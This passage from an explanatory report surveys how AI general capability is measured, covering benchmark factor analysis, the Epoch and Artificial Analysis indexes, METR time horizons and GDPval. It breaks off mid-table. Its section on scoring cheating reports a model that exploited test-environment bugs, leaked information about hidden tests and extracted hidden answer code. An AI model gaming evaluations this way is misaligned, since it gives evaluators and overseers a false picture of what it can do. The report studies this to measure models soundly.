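Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model fell above or below it. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on individual benchmarks. After he removed this trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive. Models that were unusually good for their date on one test therefore tended to be so on the others. This is the best evidence in his study for a general factor, though it could partly reflect the difference between large, expensive models and small, cheap ones released at the same time.

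Epoch AI found similar agreement when it compared how benchmarks rank models, with a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was somewhat higher between benchmarks in the same field, such as mathematics, than between those in different fields. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

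Krakauer argues that the general factor in language models peaked and then declined. He divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science because too few models had scores on it:

| Period | Models | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
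| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Krakauer suggests that abilities then began to separate, with reasoning models outperforming older kinds of model on hard mathematics and science, while the older kinds still matched them on tests of recall. He concludes that AI development is moving away from a single general ability and toward more varied ones.

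The 64% is too uncertain to support this conclusion because it comes from only four models. With four models and four tests, even random scores would give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance on average. With eight models, random scores would give a little under 50%, so the earlier 92% is clearly a real pattern. Krakauer concedes that four models can't confirm a change in structure. When he instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90% and ended at 93%.

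The decline also has two simpler explanations. Models released within a few months of each other differ less in overall quality, which lowers the correlations even if nothing else has changed. Some of the tests, including MMLU, were close to saturation by then, so the remaining differences between the best models' scores were mostly noise.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the five-benchmark scores and examined what remained. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he took this as a sign of specialized abilities that the general factor had hidden. But subtracting a component with nearly equal weights on five tests makes the remainders sum to nearly zero, which is enough to produce an average correlation close to −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at +0.59, and grade-school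 mathematics and programming at +0.53. The first correlation fell from +0.92 among the 2023–24 models to +0.13 among those of mid-2024, so this grouping may not last.

### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI proposes two explanations for why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on them all at once, which would produce much the same benchmark scores.

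The difference matters for claims about AGI. If the deep explanation is right, higher benchmark scores are also evidence about untested tasks, because the same ability would help with those too. Under the contingent explanation, the scores are evidence only about tasks that developers chose to work on. Models could still improve on all kinds of tasks, but only as long as companies could afford the data and computing power for each new skill.

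Epoch AI's second component gave a little evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic has concentrated on programming agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI considers it weaker evidence than the large sums that developers spend on specialized training data.

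One way to tell whether models have one general ability or many separate ones is to test them on an unusual task that developers haven't trained for, and see whether the models with the highest general scores also do best there. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data. The task also has to be easy enough for scores to vary, which ruled out ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. A developer could run a more direct experiment by training a model on one skill and checking whether unrelated skills improve too.

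OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* makes a case close to the deep explanation. It argues that most of a model's abilities come from one process, learning to predict text, and proposes measuring progress by how well the model does this on text kept out of its training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better:

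- GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main set of test text.
- GPT-4 scored about 0.91.
- Recent models score below 0.8.

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. This measure has no maximum score that models are about to reach, and it doesn't require anyone to choose a list of skills. But a reader can't work out from a fall from 0.91 to 0.8 what a model can now do. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which values. The measure also mainly reflects the first stage of training, and later stages can change a model's skills greatly. Prediction and benchmark scores have both improved with almost every generation, so the same objection about release dates applies to their joint rise.

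### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number based on its scores across many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which Epoch AI developed with co-authors from Google DeepMind and funding from that company. They adapted it from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a person's ability and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here, whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

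predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. It is low if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, and high if they are all about equally hard.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can compare two models that were scored on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

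The method needs a fixed starting point, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The table uses their capability estimates for two models to predict scores on WinoGrande and on an invented harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4:

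| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Invented harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

The same difference in capability changes the score by 10 percentage points on the easy test and 62 on the hard one. The formula can also use a model's scores on some tests to predict its scores on tests it hasn't taken. If a new model scored 50% on the invented test, its estimated capability would be 2.5, and its predicted score on WinoGrande would be 92%. Linking tests this way lets the index track progress for years, even though individual benchmarks saturate within months.

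Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, the trend is roughly 13 to 16 points a year, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the reference.

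### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a score is useful only for comparing models. The scale has no maximum, and no score corresponds to human ability or to AGI. In principle, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

That equality, however, comes from the formula, not the data. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. If someone replaced every capability C in the Ho formula with e^C, did the same for difficulty and adjusted the curve to match, the formula would predict exactly the same scores. But steady growth of 0.55 units a year would become growth of about 73% a year, and the graph would curve sharply upward. The data can show that one model is ahead of another,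 but whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the choice of scale.

The index also can't show that AI systems have a single general ability, because it assumes that one number is enough. Ho and colleagues admit that this assumption is "of course not the case" and say they made it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average, but it made consistent errors for some companies' models. It predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

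Some evidence suggests that the index is useful beyond the tests it combines. Ho and colleagues used it to predict the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task a model can complete, in human working time. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is probably partly because both measures rise with release date. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler formula, with the same slope for every task, to separate data on individual agent tasks, and its ranking of 74 models broadly agreed with Epoch AI's.

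Several features of the index affect how to read a particular score:

- It uses each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes, so it may overstate what a user gets from a cheaper setting.
- Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together, so a model's score can shift when other models or tests join the data.
- A specialized model may score low even if it is excellent in its own field.
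- Developers can train for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

### The Artificial Analysis index

The company Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of results on current tests. The company chooses the tests and their weights. Version 5, released on 27 October 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) states that tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the weight, a majority for the first time. Private questions reduce contamination but make it harder for outsiders to find faults in the tests.

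The company frequently replaces tests that have become too easy, so scores from different versions aren't comparable:

| Date | Version | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 50 |
| August 2026 | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

The Decoder reported that the top score under the version before 4.0 had been 73. Top scores fell twice in a year because Artificial Analysis replaced older tests with harder ones both times, not because AI got worse. For version 5, it took a set of 70 physics questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had answered correctly on every attempt, which guaranteed lower scores. It has now launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one scale.

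Changing the tests also changes the distance between models. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader before version 5 and is 12 points behind under it. Yet Kimi has the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working through a computer's command line, and would look much better in an index that gave that test more weight. Moonshot hadn't yet released Kimi's weights when version 5 appeared, and the best open-weight models available to download were 26 points behind the leader.

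The order at the top is even more sensitive. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Opus scored 46% to Astra's 42% on FrontierCode, which tests whether a software project would accept the model's code. Astra scored 63% to Opus's 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research tasks. Each of these two tests counts for 15% of the index. If the company dropped FrontierCode and gave its weight to the science test, Opus would gain about 2 points and Astra about 3, roughly erasing Opus's lead. Opus led on three of the nine tests, and five other models led on the rest.

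Even converting results into percentages involves an arbitrary choice. One of the tests compares models' work in pairs and produces an Elo rating, as in chess. To turn a rating into a percentage, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes about 66%. Dividing by 1,500 instead would give 87% and add about 3 points to the model's overall score.

How much a model reasons can affect its score more than which model it is. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, and the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. That 23-point difference is nearly twice the gap between Opus and Kimi.

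Google then took first place on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A one-point lead is little more than a tie, but this 6-point gain is large enough to suggest a real improvement on these kinds of task.

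### Rating what each task demands

Both indexes reduce a model to one number, which is little help in predicting whether it will succeed at a particular task. Zhou and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), propose describing tasks and models on the same set of scales. Their method has three parts:

1. Rate how much each task demands of each ability.
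2. Test a model on many rated tasks to estimate its level for each ability.
3. Train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from a new task's ratings whether the model will succeed.

The method uses 18 scales, each with a detailed written guide. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, the language model GPT-4o rates the questions from 0 to 5. Five of the scales cover kinds of knowledge, such as natural science, social science and everyday customs. Others cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, finding the relevant information and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Another rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

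For example, suppose a question about an unusual tax rule rates 4 for social science knowledge and 1 for quantitative reasoning, while a logistics puzzle rates 1 for knowledge and 4 for reasoning. One model handles knowledge demands up to level 5 but quantitative demands only up to level 2, and another has the reverse profile. The two models might have the same average score, so a single index would give them the same rank. The ratings predict that the first model will answer the tax question and fail the puzzle, and the second will do the opposite.

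Demand ratings can also show what a benchmark tests. If the questions in a supposed reasoning test rate low for reasoning and high for specialist knowledge, a good score is mostly evidence of knowledge. This is a form of content evidence, which most benchmarks lack. Epoch AI's method can't provide it, because it estimates a benchmark's difficulty only from how well models do. Models could score poorly because a test needs deep reasoning or because its answer key is wrong, and the method couldn't distinguish the two cases. Demand ratings are based on the content of the task, so they don't depend on which models or people have taken it.

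Zhou and colleagues report that the assessor predicts success well on individual tasks it hasn't seen, including tasks from new benchmarks, while traditional average scores have had limited success at predicting results on individual tasks. If the result holds for newer models and real work, it would be the kind of predictive evidence that claims about general ability usually lack. It would also help with Reynolds's problem of deciding when a finding carries over from one kind of task to another, because the ratings show which differences between tasks should matter.

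The method has its own weaknesses. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, may misjudge the demands of problems it can't solve, which are often the ones that separate today's leading models. People chose the 18 scales, and like the lists based on human psychology, the scales may leave out abilities that AI systems lack. The assessor's predictions would then be unreliable for any task that depends on one of those abilities.

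## Length of tasks completed: METR's time horizon

Zhou and colleagues rate the demands of a task on 18 scales. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, uses only one, the time the task takes a skilled person. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

METR's measure probably became so influential in part because it is expressed in hours of human work, which people who have never seen the tests can understand, unlike points on a capability index. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is accelerating or tapering off.

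### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current procedure, which has four steps:

1. Time skilled people on each task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes. Failed attempts don't count. If there are no reliable human times, METR uses an estimate.
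2. Run the model on the same tasks, usually six to eight times each. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR (2026) released the second version of its test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It has 228 tasks, of which the shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critical essay by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, describes one of the long tasks. The programmer must write code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies without charging anyone twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

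Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very easy and very hard tests on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025.

The curve that METR (2026) fits is a logistic curve, which can be written as:

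success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

- t is the human time for the task.
- h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the success rate is 1 ÷ 2.
- β is the slope. The higher it is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer.

A computer finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. The table shows two invented models that both have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes:

| Task length | Success rate if β = 1 | Success rate if β = 0.5 |
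|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 79% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% |

The first model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The second model's is just under 4 minutes, a sixteenth.

Real models can be closer to the second case. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.58. On the same curve, its 90% horizon would be about 7 minutes.

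### From minutes to a working week

Time horizons have grown enormously since GPT-4:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
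| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version, added May 2026) | at least 16 hours | too long to measure reliably |

The first five values come from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. An unneeded term had made the curves too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high. The value for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

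The speed of progress depends on where the trend starts and on which suite METR used. These are the doubling times that METR published in January:

| Start of trend | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

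Extending the trend in the last row therefore gives a much earlier date for any given horizon than extending the trend in the first. The March correction makes little difference here, since a 20% cut is about a third of one doubling. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR changed task suites, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made the trend between them steeper.

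METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 110 days. A working week is more than three times Opus 4.6's 12 hours, but the tasks have changed, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

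### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none is longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest. It found that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take a person only four.

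The shortage of tasks began before models' time horizons reached eight hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that determined the results in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could have trained its models on them, perhaps without meaning to.

The confidence intervals are wide as a result. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limits, one of the original study's main authors writes that he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein made the same point about Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

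Reasonable changes to the analysis also move the result for Opus 4.6 by hours, as METR showed in March:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

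In the second row, oddly, giving the model better results lowers its horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve has to be shallow to fit those failures. A shallow curve also falls slowly for long tasks, where there are few tasks to lower it, so it crosses 50% later. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner.

All four values are within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours. They make it unwise to rank two leading models by a difference of an hour or two, but they don't cast doubt on the growth since 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes.

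### How to score cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and couldn't produce a reliable time horizon. The model cheated in more of its attempts than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

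The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none published |

Counting Sol's cheating attempts as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

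The standard rule counts cheating as failure. This suits the question of whether the model did the job, because a client who asked for working software would not accept a trick that fools the tests. The rule is less suited to estimating what the model can do, because Sol may have cheated on tasks it could have solved. METR considered none of the three values robust, and instead used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

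### Marcus's objection to the 50% bar

When Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the chart in May 2026, some commentators worried that METR could no longer measure the best models. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at an arbitrary 50% success rate. The suite could still measure plenty of progress if METR required 80% success, and more at 95%. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI and thinks a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address it.

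Results from 2025 seem to support him. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the original suite. Three months later, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice as long, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

However, METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve as the 50% horizon, and that curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and METR notes that this can lower the 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks. Over the longer run, METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. Marcus's objection is therefore a stronger argument against treating "12 hours" as a level of competence than against the trend.

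Nobody can currently measure time horizons at 95% or 99% reliability. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98% without cheating, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

A 50% success rate is more useful when the work is easy to check. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the user can run the model again. Retries help less than they would if attempts at the same task were independent, in which case three tries would produce at least one correct answer 88% of the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so even unlimited retries would probably have solved only about two thirds. If nobody can easily check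 the work, as with a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis, a 50% success rate may be worth very little. METR accepts that some tasks need a success rate above 98% before they are worth automating.

### What an hour of human work means

METR explains that the hours in a 12-hour horizon describe the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work alone. It adds that AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

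METR timed people who were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR says that most of the people it timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but it thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their normal job. If so, the horizons are too long when used to judge whether AI could replace such experts.

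Marcus and Davis raise the more basic objection that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. METR concedes that it is "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model. For example, ordinary people learn the ARC-AGI-3 games in minutes, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on them when its software horizon was about 12 hours. The harness explains part of that low score, though probably not all. Even within software, human effort may not predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. METR would have expected one, since the price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

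### Horizons outside software

The time horizon would be better evidence of general ability if it were similar in other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing benchmarks to estimate horizons for other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, though the data were often less reliable than in the original study. Horizons grew exponentially in these fields too, but their lengths differed greatly. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly.

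If that ratio applied to a model with a five-hour software horizon, its horizon for such computer tasks would be 3 to 8 minutes. Physical work can be harder still. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

A model therefore has many time horizons, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Combining them into a single "general" horizon would again raise the problem of how to weight and average uneven results. The software horizon is strong evidence about one important kind of work, but it provides little evidence about whether a model matches an educated adult across the full range of abilities or how efficiently it learns something new.

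### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks are also less messy than most software work. Witkin cites METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. The original study found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

METR later compared automatic scoring with what it calls holistic scoring, which considers the overall quality of the work. A program might only check that new code passes its tests, while an experienced programmer would also check that the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" under holistic scoring. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that, in a related test, human maintainers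 rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the changes were of poor quality or broke project conventions. Automatic scores can therefore greatly overstate how often an agent produces work that a project would accept.

Longer horizons also don't necessarily make people more productive. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that in METR's trial of AI tools from early 2025, experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI, even though the best models of that time already had horizons of about an hour. Developers have to write instructions, wait for the result, check it and correct it, and none of that time is included when the model is tested alone.

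That result is now old, and later evidence suggests the opposite. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which claims that AI may be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. However, the trial measured how long developers spent on tasks, whereas the later study concerns the progress of a whole company whose staff are unusually skilled at using AI. The redactions also make the later claim harder to check.

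OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed without human help at the work of the company's own researchers. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

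These rates are much lower than the time horizon would suggest. For a model with a 40-hour horizon and the same slope as Opus 4.5, METR's curve would give a success rate of about 82% on three-hour tasks and 75% on six-hour tasks. Even with a 12-hour horizon, the rates would be about 69% and 60%. The comparison is rough, because some agents at OpenAI may not have used the best model, and the company estimated both task lengths and success. But the gap is large, and in the direction METR's comparison of scoring methods would predict.

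In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data like these to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He is partly criticizing those extrapolations, which go beyond anything METR has measured. OpenAI's figures still show rapid progress, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

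### Measures that don't rely on passing a test

METR has also tried a cost-based measure called the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* defines it as the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

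This approach counts partial progress and includes the price of computing power, which the time horizon leaves out. But it only works for tasks whose results can be measured on a single numerical scale, and the human cost is very uncertain because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, but the same models can finish week-long programming projects, and many jobs involve choosing what is worth testing and telling a good argument from a bad one. Judgement tasks are also much harder to add to the chart, because METR's researchers have to agree on what counts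 as a useful test or a good argument before they can record a pass or a fail.

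## Paid work as the yardstick: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and contract definitions

Clients and employers already judge whether paid work is good enough. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The idea is older than OpenAI. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He wanted general systems that could learn a job as people do. Without that condition, thousands of separate programs, one for each job, could pass the test together though none was general.

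### What "most", "work" and "outperform" would have to mean

The share of work a machine can do depends on how we count it. In an economy with 60 carers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 lawyers who earn $150,000, a machine that did all the legal work and none of the care would cover 40% of the jobs but 77% of the wages. Neither count includes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. The wage count would also change once the machine was in use, because the machine would lower the price of legal work.

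"Work" could mean tasks, projects or whole jobs. An accountant prepares tax returns but also finds out what the client forgot to mention and is responsible for any mistakes. A system could therefore do every task on a written list and still be unable to hold the job.

OpenAI's "outperform" could mean better, faster or cheaper, and the comparison could be with a typical worker or a leading specialist. Nilsson's "acceptably" is a lower standard. OpenAI also requires the system to be "highly autonomous". A system whose every result needs a professional's approval might make that professional far more productive without meeting the definition.

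### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of paid work. To choose the occupations, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay among those that are mostly digital, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks, weighted by importance and similar factors, are digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

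Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and a professional's finished work. In one task, the worker prepares a price quote for a medical equipment client from a spreadsheet of prices and has to look up international standards. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

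OpenAI tested models on 220 of these tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabeled work from the model and the professional, and chose the better one or called it a tie. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

When GDPval launched, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score of 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

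Because the score counts ties as well as wins, a model equal to a professional would score somewhat above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that. On these tasks, graders preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred an experienced professional's.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* has more recent results for the public tasks. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had an Elo rating of 1,890 and GPT-5.5 had 1,769. By the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer Opus's work about two times in three. But the leaderboard's AI judge compares models only with one another, so the ratings don't show how either model compares with a person.

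### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published a similar test in the same month as OpenAI's paper, with very different results. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. After checking and cleaning, 240 projects remained, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and simple games. The projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours.

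An AI system gets the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well, such that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

The scores have risen quickly, but from almost nothing:

| System | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
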